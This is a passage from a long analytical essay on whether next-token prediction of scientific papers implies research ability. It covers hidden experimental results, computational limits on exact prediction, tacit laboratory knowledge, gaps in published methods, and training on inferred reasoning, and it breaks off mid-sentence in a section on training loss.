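Sempere also questioned whether the mathematics applies to discoveries. To extend their result from independent samples to language, Barnett and Besiroglu treat text as stationary and ergodic, which means that its statistics don't change over time and a long enough sample reveals all of them. They acknowledge that this isn't strictly true of language. Sempere wondered whether it might fail for texts containing new discoveries, and asked whether the relevant texts were those that people could write or those that they ever will. The concern is reasonable, because a discovery changes what researchers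 write afterwards. A model that closely matches the papers from before a discovery could therefore match later papers poorly.

### Results that nobody measured

Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge to be arbitrarily strong, with unlimited time and any useful tools. But the ideal judge in their formula has only the text and the probabilities of its tokens. For an experimental paper, a judge who can repeat the experiment has a large advantage over that one.

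In the greenhouse example, suppose each treatment always has the same effect, three treatments in four make plants taller, and human reports are always accurate. A model that matches the distribution writes "taller" in three reports out of four without growing any plants. No reader could tell its reports from the human ones, however many they read. But a judge who repeated the trials would find that the human reports were all right, while each of the model's was right with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent. On average, the judge would need to check fewer than three of the model's reports to find a wrong one.

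In a post, Barnett simplifies research to the task of writing high-quality papers, acknowledging that real research involves more. Barnett argues that if the papers are good, and free of fraud and statistical manipulation, whatever produced them presumably carries out the other steps reliably too. However, a paper with invented measurements is fraudulent however well it reads, and a reader often can't tell that they were invented. If we count only papers whose results hold up, the inference to competence is much stronger, but we can no longer tell from a model's loss whether it has met the standard.

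A system that writes a sound paper may have done little of the research in it. The Transmitter's *The next unit of science* describes Paper Orchestra, a Google system that turns a researcher's raw lab notes into a manuscript ready for submission in about 40 minutes. If the notes are good, the manuscript may be too, but the people in the laboratory did the experiments.

Another commenter objected that most science requires looking at the world, which is why people spend so much on scientific equipment. Barnett agreed that science requires much more than reasoning, and said the method was mainly meant to predict when models would reason as well as people, reliably and at length. He also questioned the post's assumption that such models would soon transform the world. This concession substantially narrows the conclusion, from models being able to do research to models being able to do the thinking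 that research involves.

Even this weaker conclusion covers more in some fields than in others. A mathematical proof contains the evidence for its own correctness, so a judge with enough time can check every step. If such a judge couldn't tell a model's proofs from human ones, the model would have to produce valid proofs about as often as mathematicians do. In an experimental paper, a judge can check whether the design suits the question and whether the conclusions follow from the numbers. Experimental papers indistinguishable from human ones would be good evidence that the model could design experiments and interpret results, but no evidence that anyone had measured the numbers.

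## What theory says about hidden facts and hard computations

Authors usually know how their experiment came out before they start writing the paper, but a predictor given only the introduction lacks that information. Suppose 70 per cent of papers with a certain introduction report that the drug worked, and nothing in the introduction hints at which ones. A predictor that gives "worked" a probability of 70 per cent matches the distribution, with an average loss of 0.88 bits on that word, but its prediction doesn't establish whether the drug in any one paper works.

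If someone asks this predictor to write the paper, it draws the result at random with the same odds. In seven papers out of ten it invents a success, with matching patient numbers and side effects, and it may report a success in one paper and a failure in another for the same drug. Better prediction wouldn't fix this. A model that wrote that nobody had run the trial yet would have a higher loss, because published papers almost never include that statement.

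*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the general formula. Write *x* for the preceding text, *y* for the next token and *c* for the hidden circumstances behind them. Then, summing over all the possible circumstances,

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

An ideal predictor computes the probability of each possible set of circumstances given the text, then averages its predictions over them, weighted by those probabilities. In the drug example, the trial either succeeded or failed, and the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

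Averaging does not make predictions worse when the text already contains everything about the circumstances that matters for what follows. The text is then a sufficient statistic, meaning that someone who also knew the circumstances would give the next token the same probabilities. A mathematical theorem comes close, because its statement and definitions determine whether it is true, and the predictor only has to work it out. The introduction to the drug trial falls short by 0.88 bits, the amount by which learning the result in advance would reduce a reader's prediction loss.

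### Guesses that a model takes as evidence

The problem gets worse when the predictor continues writing, because it treats the result it invented as if a researcher had reported it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this mistake with a game in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The model predicts these records as well as possible. It gives each box a probability of one half of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly expects a prize.

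When the model chooses the box itself, it picks one at random and then assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, since every opened box in the records held one. The correct probability is still one half. Unlike the expert, the model chose without knowing where the prize was, so its choice is not evidence of the prize's location.

The remedy is to treat whatever the model produced as an intervention, written do(*a*). Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the model's action and *o* what it observes afterwards. Ordinary prediction weighs each possible θ by P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a). With an intervention, the middle factor drops out:

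P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The model may learn from the effects of its action but not from having taken it.

In the drug example, suppose now that 70 per cent of such drugs work and that a trial is right nine times in ten. The model writes up an imaginary successful trial, and someone then adds the report of a real trial that failed. If the model counts both as evidence, they cancel out, and it still puts the chance that the drug works at 70 per cent. If it counted only the real trial, as it should, it would put the chance at 21 per cent.

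The same error can stop a model from learning by trial. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in the model's records pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If the model treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best one, relative to any other arm, by six. Getting no payout divides those odds by only three, so a failed pull still doubles them. In one run of 20 pulls, the model chose the same bad arm 18 times in a row, and it settled on the best arm in only one of three runs. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it had mostly settled on the best arm by the end of all three runs.

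Researchers' choices also reflect things they know but don't report. A team may test a dose of 40 milligrams because an unpublished pilot went well at that dose. A model that has learned from such papers and picks 40 milligrams arbitrarily will predict that its trial will go as well as one based on a pilot.

How much this matters depends on how much the text reveals about the hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations reveal a lot. When they don't, one remedy is to let the model act during training and have an expert show what the expert would have done in its place, but finished papers contain no such corrections. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and pointed out that more recordings wouldn't solve it, because the hidden facts would be missing from those too.

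### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks text prediction is the wrong kind of learning. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, he said that language models can predict what a person would say but "don't have the ability to predict what will happen". In his view, people have a model of the world, but a program doesn't acquire one just by mimicking them.

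Patel replied that next-token prediction does mean predicting what comes next and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what models should say, "not what the world will give them in response to what they do". He added that a model in use is never surprised in any meaningful sense, because nothing that happens afterwards changes it.

Sutton's distinction fits ordinary conversation, where the next words are mostly a person's choice. It fits scientific papers less well because, as Nardo pointed out, nature partly determines the results they report. In training on those results, a model predicts what will happen and the software checks the prediction against what did happen, even though somebody else ran the experiment.

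The objection is stronger after training. When the model writes the results section itself, nothing corrects the results it invents. If laboratory staff type in the real result, the model's next predictions will change but its weights won't, and Sutton wouldn't call that learning. He treats mathematics differently. He told Patel that working out the consequences of assumptions is a matter of computation and that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned".

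### Learning to experiment by watching

Sutton proposes instead that a learner try things and see what works. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learner could learn how to try things by watching someone else do it, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

Their simplest task had five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others in ways that changed every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the rest. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best variable to change. The learner trained only on records of these episodes, by predicting the expert's next action, which is close to how a language model learns from text.

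In all the training episodes, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act for itself in episodes where D was the strongest influence on E, or lay on the path between the strongest influence and E. The learner ran the experiments, found the new connection and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best ones than the choices of four simpler rules, including one that repeated whatever had given the highest value of E and one that relied on correlations.

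In a harder version, only five of the ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which five. The learner experimented correctly on combinations of variables it had never seen anyone test, setting each relevant variable once and leaving the others alone.

The team also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In each episode, one feature of some objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could alter objects to find out which feature counted. Its prompt contained four worked episodes in which only two of the features counted. The model could then solve new episodes in which the third feature counted, but only if the worked episodes included explanations and reasoning. It also had help from the researchers, who chose the worked episodes based on how well the model performed with them on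 the two familiar features.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that a system that only optimises some property of observed data can never get beyond associations. Lampinen and colleagues reply that much of the data in text comes from people intervening in the world. The data in a scientific paper still come from interventions even if the reader didn't carry them out. Scientific articles, and even accounts of someone fixing a program, describe the intervention and its outcome, and often include an explanation.

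These experiments counter the strong form of Sutton's objection, that learning from other people's behaviour can't teach anyone to find out new things. They also confirm part of it, since watching alone wasn't enough and the learner had to intervene for itself at test time. The worlds were tiny, with a short list of possible experiments, and Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

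The learner in the five-variable task avoided the mistake in the game with the boxes because the expert had no private knowledge. The expert worked out the influences from experiments that appeared in full in the records. Text resembles those records when researchers write down why they chose an experiment, but it resembles the game with the boxes when they leave the reason out.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

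Some facts that look hidden are only hard to work out. If the introduction gives the drug's chemical structure, a large enough calculation might reveal some of what the drug does in the body. The predictor would then have the information it needs but too little time to do the calculation.

*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves that exact prediction can take too long even for text that is easy to check. Its example is a logic puzzle followed by one of its solutions. In the puzzle "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", a solution makes each letter true or false so that the whole statement is true. Making A, B and D true and C false is a solution, which takes a few seconds to verify. Of the 16 possible assignments, 11 are solutions, and A is true in 8 of them. If every solution is equally likely to follow the puzzle, a perfect predictor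 gives "true" a probability of 8/11 for the first letter.

The predictor can go through every assignment when there are four letters, but with 300 letters there are about 10⁹⁰. The proof shows that a program that quickly computed next-token probabilities could also quickly decide whether any such puzzle has a solution. Adding a new letter Z at the front turns any puzzle into "not Z, or the old puzzle holds". Making Z false always solves the new puzzle, and making Z true solves it only if the old one has a solution. The probability that the first value is "true" is therefore above zero exactly when the old puzzle can be solved.

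Computer scientists widely believe that no program can do this. The exact assumption, written NP ⊄ P/poly, is that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast method of solution, even with a table of precomputed help for each length of puzzle. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's length, and the table's size must also stay within such a limit. A trained model's internal numbers count as such a table, so the theorem holds however much data and computing power went into training. Under the same assumption, no such model can get within a fixed factor of the right probability in every case, or give every statement that is true by logic alone a higher probability than every statement that contradicts itself.

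These results concern the worst cases as the puzzles get longer. They don't imply that a model will fail at puzzles of any particular length. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most kinds of text that are easy to check are affected.

Ordinary writing can have the same difficulty in a milder form. The forum post *Theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* gives the example of a detective novel, where the novelist can easily choose the culprit and then plant clues, but a reader has to work out the culprit from the clues. In Twenty Questions, a person thinks of an object and answers truthfully. A model that only continues the transcript has not chosen an object, so for each question it has to estimate how many of the objects that fit all the earlier answers would get a "yes". As with the prime-factor list, the writer starts with information that appears only later in the text.

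A model can avoid the problem by first writing notes that the reader doesn't see. It picks the object or the culprit in the notes and then works forwards, as a person would. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text greatly expands what a model can produce if the hidden text comes before the visible text. But the probability of the visible text then becomes hard to compute, because it is a sum over all the notes that could have led to it.

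*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that a model generating one token after another can simulate any computer, given enough intermediate text, and concludes that its failures can't be due to inherent computational limits. This is compatible with the theorem about puzzles, which concerns a model that must give the right probability after a limited amount of work. The result is weak evidence of research ability, since the proof also applies to untrained models with random internal numbers.

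### From the perfect predictor to possible ones

If human text contained logic puzzles of every length with their solutions, a predictor that matched the text exactly could solve all of them. It could also find any mathematical proof of manageable length, because the search for a proof can be translated into such a puzzle. This predictor could do research, but on the usual assumption nobody can build it at a practical size.

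A perfect predictor's abilities don't automatically carry over to models that predict almost as well, because rare hard puzzles, like the lists of primes, hardly affect the average loss. The argument applies to models that could exist only if research ability rises as excess loss falls, and rises early enough for such models to have it. We can't establish this from the behaviour of a perfect predictor.

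The impossibility of exact prediction is just as weak an argument against machines doing research. Human researchers can't solve arbitrary puzzles quickly either, yet they wrote their papers with a feasible amount of thought and laboratory time. A model with room for notes and access to instruments could also go from a question through an experiment to a good paper, without being able to calculate the probabilities of the papers others might write.

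Training on finished text, though, rewards a model for prediction and may not teach it to work forward to a result. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* argues that a model can fit the text by a shortcut, because in training it always sees the true text so far, and reports that two kinds of network trained this way failed a small planning task. In a maze with a single long corridor to the exit, for example, every step after the first turn follows from the one before. A model that is given the first turn can therefore predict nearly all of the route without learning to choose that turn. In a research paper, the first turn might be the idea that made the project work.

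*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a more encouraging theorem. It replaces the perfect predictor with a model whose text no judge with limited computing power can distinguish from the training text, and shows that minimising next-token loss is enough to produce one. Nobody has to train the judge or know what it would check. Training a model to predict only the next token can therefore produce longer-range coherence, although the theorem assumes that the loss reaches its minimum, which may not happen in real training.

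Such judges see only text, so they can't catch invented results either. *Towards Formalizing Skepticism of Autoregressive Language Models*, a 2026 survey of arguments that language models are limited, separates limits in principle from those that happen to hold. A model that only reads and writes can't, in principle, know the outcome of a trial if the text leaves it open. That limit goes away once somebody runs the trial and gives the model the result.

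## What the written record of science leaves out

Scientists usually write a paper once most of the research is over, and they leave out much of what happened. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar (1964) answered yes. He meant that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, not that they get their facts wrong. Biologists, he said, write the results section as if observations had flooded into an empty mind, and wait until the discussion to pretend to wonder what it all means. He argued that scientists actually start with an expectation, which determines the experiments they do and the observations they count as relevant. The expectation comes from guesswork or inspiration, which many scientists seemed to him ashamed to admit.

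Medawar conceded that he was exaggerating, and many papers now state a hypothesis in the introduction, but it is usually the one the researchers kept. In the greenhouse trial, the gardener may have had three other ideas about why plants grow taller and dropped them without recording them. A model trained on the paper can learn which explanations go with which experiments, but it gets little practice at choosing between an idea that worked and one the gardener was right to drop.

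### Knowledge that people pass on in person

Researchers also know things they can't easily put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. The standard example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, in a curve that depends on the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and reading it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

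The sociologist Harry Collins has spent decades studying how physicists pass on such knowledge. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed members of laboratories that were building a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins could tell who had acquired the knowledge by whether their laser worked. Written instructions were not enough, and other laboratories succeeded only after visiting people with a working laser, receiving a visit from them, or talking with them at length. The originators could make the laser work but couldn't say exactly which of their actions mattered.

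Physicists later understood one of these things. The laser needs a heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, and the laser would fail. In laboratories with a working laser, the capacitor hung upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) explains that this kept the connecting lead short, and a short lead has low inductance, so it does little to resist a sudden pulse of current. People could copy the arrangement without knowing the reason for it.

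An editorial in Nature describes a Russian group's experiment in which a sapphire crystal hung from a greased thread. Western researchers struggled for years with various lubricants to get similar results. They eventually noticed that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

The sapphire case is a difficulty for the argument that predicting text well implies the ability to do research. A model could lower its loss by learning that the Russian group's papers report better results than other groups' papers, without learning anything about the grease. To predict an effect well, a model needs to represent the cause only as far as the cause affects the text, and here the group's name would predict the results almost as well as knowledge of the grease.

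Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot put, or have not put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. This covers both the bicycle and the capacitor. If scientists simply haven't recorded the knowledge, somebody may later write it down, as physicists eventually did with the capacitor. But new gaps keep appearing in the written record, because researchers at the frontier are always doing things that nobody has described yet.

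### Deciding what to ignore

Scientists have far too much to read, and Collins and Thorne argue that they choose among papers largely by tacit knowledge. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard way of detecting the waves, and asked whether they would follow it up. One physicist said that the author knew how to write a scientific paper, but the group recognised the paper as fringe science and left it alone. Their reasons were that they had never heard of the author or the journal, and that the author had achieved little. The journal's contributors also mostly cited one another, and the paper looked to them like a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins added a reason the physicists hadn't given, that their training had taught them where to look and what to take for granted.

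A model could find some of these reasons in public records, for instance by counting the author's earlier papers. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might happen to learn similar criteria from the statistics of text, but they object that such statistics would rule out every radical idea from the start, since hardly anyone has written about it at first. The physicists knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein. Physicists had also listened to Joe Weber when he claimed that one type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed.

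According to Collins and Thorne, scientists learn this kind of judgement mainly by talking in small, closed groups, and models have no access to these conversations. Collins thinks much of the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any one member. Taber (2013), reviewing a book by Collins, explains the idea by comparing the people in a society to the connected neurones in a brain.

The objection about statistics holds only if a model would judge ideas by how often people mention them. A predictor could do better, because the literature also shows which unpopular ideas were later accepted, and telling these apart from the ones that disappeared would help it predict later papers. The point about conversation is harder to answer, because experts argue about new ideas mostly in speech, and little of that argument ends up in training text.

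Collins and Thorne made up a new version of the Monty Hall problem to show how far models depend on what people have already written. In the original, a game show contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for the one with a car. The other two hold goats. The host opens one of the remaining boxes to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse.

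In April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave this puzzle to 20 models, and the advice in every answer was to change boxes. Some answers mentioned the apocalypse, but only as a detail that made no difference. Fourteen people also answered the puzzle after being given an explanation of the original problem. Collins and Thorne set aside four of their replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because the respondents focused on disputing the original solution. The other ten people all said that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car.

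This difference is hard to interpret. Nothing in the puzzle shows which prize the contestant wants, and the models' advice is right for anyone who wants the car. Developers had also trained the models to answer questions as assistants, so the test is weak evidence about what text prediction alone can achieve. Collins and Thorne expect models to pass the test within a year or two, once people have written about it, and they would credit those people for the improvement.

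That explanation fits one of their own examples poorly. In 2023, ChatGPT missed the point of a version with glass doors, but it later learned to handle it. Collins then tried a version with opaque doors in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT answered perfectly. Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how. People's discussion of the glass doors may have helped, but only if the model drew a general lesson from it. Their claim that models fail as soon as a question has no written discussion behind it is also too strong, because AI systems have since found proofs for open problems.

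### Missing methods and missing results

One way to measure how much a paper leaves out is to try to repeat the work. In *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) selected 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. For each experiment, they tried to design a complete protocol from the paper and its supplementary files, and recorded how much they had to ask the original authors. They could not have repeated any of the experiments from the paper alone.

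| Clarification needed from the authors | Number of experiments |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Few points | 17 |
| Some | 77 |
| Moderate | 60 |
| Strong | 29 |
| Extreme | 10 |

The written description of one of the 17 experiments in the mildest group left out catalogue numbers for its materials, the cell density at one stage, and some instrument settings. The description of one of the ten worst cases also left out how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, which days they took measurements, and how they calculated the ratios they reported.

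Errington and colleagues found no public data for 131 of the experiments, and the original authors shared none. The original authors were very or extremely helpful in clarifying the methods of 41 per cent of the experiments, but for 32 per cent they were no help at all or didn't reply. Other scientists had reviewed the protocols, but two-thirds still needed changes once laboratory work began. The project completed 50 experiments.

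Scientists can put many of the missing details into words, unlike tacit knowledge such as how to balance on a bicycle. When asked, one team supplied the strain and age of its mice, the details of its injections and its full microscopy protocol. It also shared an assay it had left out of the paper because the journal limited supplementary figures. The project published step-by-step protocols and all the data for its own replications. *Establishing Institutional Scores With the Rigor and Transparency Index*, which rated the reporting in more than two million papers, gave these replication reports an average score of 7.61, against 3.40 for the original papers. So scientists could give models a much fuller account of bench work than they do now.

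Researchers also leave out whole studies. Errington and colleagues note that reporting only the experiments that "worked" biases the literature, and this bias would mislead people who relied on even a perfect predictor of it. Suppose that 40 of every 100 greenhouse treatments make plants taller, and that gardeners write up 90 per cent of their successes but only 20 per cent of their failures. They then publish 36 successes and 12 failures, so 75 per cent of the published results are successes. A predictor that gives "taller" a probability of 75 per cent matches the reports exactly, but anyone who used it to choose treatments would be far too optimistic. More reports of the same kind wouldn't help. Someone who knew how often gardeners write up each kind of result could calculate the true success rate of 40 per cent, but still couldn't tell which treatments had failed.

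Scientists sometimes publish their failures. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers 11 cancer papers for which the team had published a replication plan but did not complete all the planned experiments. In four cases, the team began laboratory work and stopped without any result. Few laboratories publish such accounts, and this one exists because the project had committed to its plans in print.

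### Records of work in progress

In *Process vs. Product*, Steve Newman objects that models are trained on finished stories and working code, but not on the editing and debugging that produced them. Someone writing a textbook may realise halfway through a chapter that it depends on an idea planned for later, and then revise the outline. A language model is trained only to add the next word. Newman also points out that schools teach long multiplication by showing children the steps, not by giving them pairs of numbers with the answers. In ten attempts, GPT-4 never correctly multiplied 3,523 by 5,573.

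Many web pages explain long multiplication step by step, so the multiplication example doesn't show that the process was missing from the training text. GPT-4 was probably trained on some of these pages and still didn't carry out the steps reliably. Newman considered whether models might learn to work through a complex task step by step in words, perhaps with relevant examples added to their training, but was sceptical. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to do this.

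People also keep many records of their work in progress. Programmers keep version histories, which show each change to a program and often the reason for it. Some journals publish referees' reports along with the authors' replies. In the Polymath projects, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers started on his blog in 2009, mathematicians work on open problems in public comments and post ideas that turn out not to work. Bench scientists record their daily work in notebooks, but most of these stay in the laboratory.

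Newman describes a model that Google trained on this kind of record, the sequence of edits its programmers made while writing code. Starting from a blank file, the model wrote a working skeleton of a program and then added features one at a time, going back to change earlier parts where necessary, much as a programmer would. But the record contained only edits to the file. It left out any thinking the programmers did between edits and any times they ran the program to see what it did.

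The problem is smaller in mathematics and computing than in most other fields, because readers can check a proof or run a program with little beyond what is on the page. But Collins pointed out in 1974 that even algebra has a tacit side. Pupils learn that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in print, that it can stand for different quantities in different problems, and that a capital X may mean something else. Collins thought that even a list of every past use of *x* couldn't guide anyone in using it in future. Language models learn from something much like that list, and they use *x* correctly in new problems. A model can therefore pick up some tacit knowledge from text that never states it, if the text shows people using it. It couldn't learn about the grease on the thread this way, because the papers gave no sign of it.

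Work with cells, animals and instruments is near the opposite extreme from mathematics. Collins and Thorne might disagree about molecular biology. They call it "hypernormal", meaning that researchers agree so completely on procedures that they advance by solving large numbers of set puzzles, and Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute. But when everyone in a field knows a procedure, researchers have less reason to write it down. One of the cancer papers described its peptide synthesis only in general terms, as a "standard" technique, and neither the paper nor the references it cited contained a detailed protocol.

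### Filling in the missing reasoning

Readers often supply reasoning that a text omits, as a mathematician does on reading "it follows that". In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had a language model do this for training text. They treat each passage as the product of unwritten thoughts. An ordinary model has to average over the possible thoughts, as it does over other hidden circumstances, but Ruan and colleagues inserted a plausible thought before each passage in the training text.

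The researchers started with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and trained it further on web pages about mathematics. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, read these pages about eight sentences at a time and wrote down the background knowledge and reasoning steps behind each passage. The researchers trained each version in the comparison on 8 billion tokens. One version used fresh text, while the others used only 480 million tokens of real text, which the researchers repeated, paraphrased or supplemented. They tested the versions on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

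| Training text | MATH, % correct | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Fresh real text, never repeated | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Real text with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

The model trained with inferred thoughts did better than one trained on nearly 17 times as much real text. Part of the gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of mathematics, which the smaller model would learn from the thoughts GPT-4o-mini wrote. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases with reasoning, and these helped less, so pairing each thought with the passage it explains seems to have helped too.

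Ruan and colleagues also tested whether the small model could write the thoughts itself, after a start on 240 million tokens of text to which GPT-4o-mini had added thoughts. The small model wrote four candidate thoughts for each passage. Software then picked one at random, with chances in proportion to the weight

w = p(Z) p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

where p(Z) is the thought's probability before the passage, p(X | Z) is the passage's probability given the thought, and q(Z | X) is the probability that the model writes the thought after reading the passage. Suppose that the passage reports taller plants. The thought "this treatment speeds up cell division" might have a probability of 0.02 before the passage and 0.3 after it, and give the passage a probability of 0.6. Its weight is 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.3, or 0.04. The thought "the plants are about to grow taller" predicts the passage better, at 0.9. But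 it is an unlikely thought to have in advance (0.005) and an easy one to write in hindsight (0.5), so its weight is only 0.009. The rule favours thoughts that someone could plausibly have had before knowing the result.

The researchers trained a new model on the chosen thoughts, had it write thoughts for the next round, and repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and were higher than those of models trained on the same number of tokens from real text alone. This is better evidence that inference itself adds something, although GPT-4o-mini had provided the first examples.

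In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web pages, and the other on about a third as many pages, each followed by an existing model's attempt to think through the page as an expert would. The second model scored 50.1 per cent on GSM8K, against 19.2 for the first, and 21.8 per cent on MATH, against 9.1. In a related test, thinking written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model led to better results on most benchmarks than thinking written by a 7-billion-parameter one, so stronger models don't always write more useful thinking.

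The benefit of inserting thoughts into training text depends on the model. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, trained Llama-3-8B on another 10.5 billion tokens. Its average score on five reasoning benchmarks rose from 4.8 to 10.0 per cent with raw text, and to 22.2 per cent with inserted thoughts. Both kinds of text made Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, perform worse. Its GSM8K score fell from 90.7 per cent to 82.2 with raw text and to 63.9 with inserted thoughts. The score recovered to 89.1 per cent after Tan and colleagues added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model when its own thoughts led to a good prediction of the text that followed.

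These benchmarks consist largely of exam questions. A study by Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026), in *COGTRL*, comes closer to research. They extracted the goal, constraints and method from 4,990 papers, and GPT-4o wrote a reason for each step of the method. They then trained models with 3 billion parameters to plan a method for a new goal, and tested them on goals from papers in AI and materials science. AI judges scored the plans:

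| Training of the Llama model | AI papers | Materials science papers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of steps only | 42.4 | 45.8 |
| Examples of steps with reasons | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps only | 48.5 | 50.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps with reasons | 52.6 | 55.6 |

The reasons helped in every comparison, by two to five points. In blind comparisons, human experts also preferred the full method's plans to the alternatives 71 per cent of the time. But nobody carried out the plans, so the scores measure how sound they look, not whether they work. Kumbhar and colleagues also had no record of the researchers' real reasoning to compare with GPT-4o's version. GPT-4o wrote its reasons from the goal and the finished method, so it may well have produced the kind of tidy story that Medawar complained about.

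### What a model cannot infer

A model can infer a missing thought only if the thought made some difference to the text. By Bayes' rule, its probability after reading is

p(Z | X) = p(Z) p(X | Z) / p(X)

where p(X) is the passage's average probability over all the thoughts that could lie behind it. If the passage would have been the same whatever the researchers thought or did, then p(X | Z) equals p(X), and the two cancel. The reader is left with p(Z), the probability from before reading the passage. The laser's circuit diagram, for instance, is the same whether the capacitor is on the bench or above the electrode.

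General knowledge can sometimes fill such a gap. A model that knew enough electronics might work out that a long lead would spoil the pulse, even though the diagram gives no lengths. But it could hardly have worked out that a particular physicist ran a thread across his nose. Even a correct description of a manual technique doesn't give the reader the skill, just as Polanyi's cyclist couldn't learn to balance by reading.

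A model can easily invent unpublished failures. If a paper reports a trial at 40 milligrams, a model could plausibly add that the team first tried 20 milligrams and found it too weak. The paper doesn't show whether anyone tried 20 milligrams, or what happened if they did. A later model trained on this invented failure might treat it as evidence. Ortega and colleagues described this mistake in models that treat their own guesses as observations. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that thoughts about one short passage at a time may also miss the planning behind something as long as a research paper.

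A machine might not need every unwritten trick before it could do research. The Canadian laboratory that built the first of these lasers had nobody to visit, so its staff had to find a working arrangement by trial and error. A model with access to a laboratory could do the same. It could also learn from people. Collins and Thorne can imagine a model joining a group of experts and picking up understanding from their conversations, although they think it would need an apprenticeship in physics first. A model that has only read the papers would start its bench work in much the same position as the laboratories that had only the laser's circuit diagram.

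## How much research text affects a model's training loss

Some of the reasoning behind a piece of research does reach the page. How hard training pushes a model to learn it depends on how much it lowers the loss, and developers mix research papers with web pages, code and much else. The average loss is the sum, over all the kinds of text, of each kind's share of the tokens (*s*) times the loss on it (*L*):

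average loss = s₁L₁ + s₂L₂ + s₃L₃ + …

If a model improves on only one kind of text, the average falls by the improvement times that kind's share.

Suppose research text makes up 3 per cent of the training tokens, and one in a thousand of those tokens depends on a research insight. In a report on the greenhouse trial, these might be the words that name cell division as the cause. Suppose also that a model with the insight gives each such token about 20 times the probability that a model without it would, which lowers the loss on that token by 3 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.03 × 0.001 × 3, or 0.00009 nats per token, which is about one part in 22,000 of a starting loss of about 2 nats.

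### Whether anyone would notice

Comparing the average losses of a few models wouldn't reveal a change this small. A model's final loss depends partly on its seed, the number that sets its random starting values and the order of its training text. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues trained a model with 50 million parameters five times, changing only the seed, and the losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 for a larger model with much less training text. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the loss curves of runs that differed only in seed were more than 0.01 nats apart on average. Even repeat runs with the same nominal seed differed by up to 0.0029 nats in *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026).

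Formulas that predict loss from a model's size and training text also have errors far larger than 0.00009. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two such formulas to smaller models and used them to predict the loss of a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

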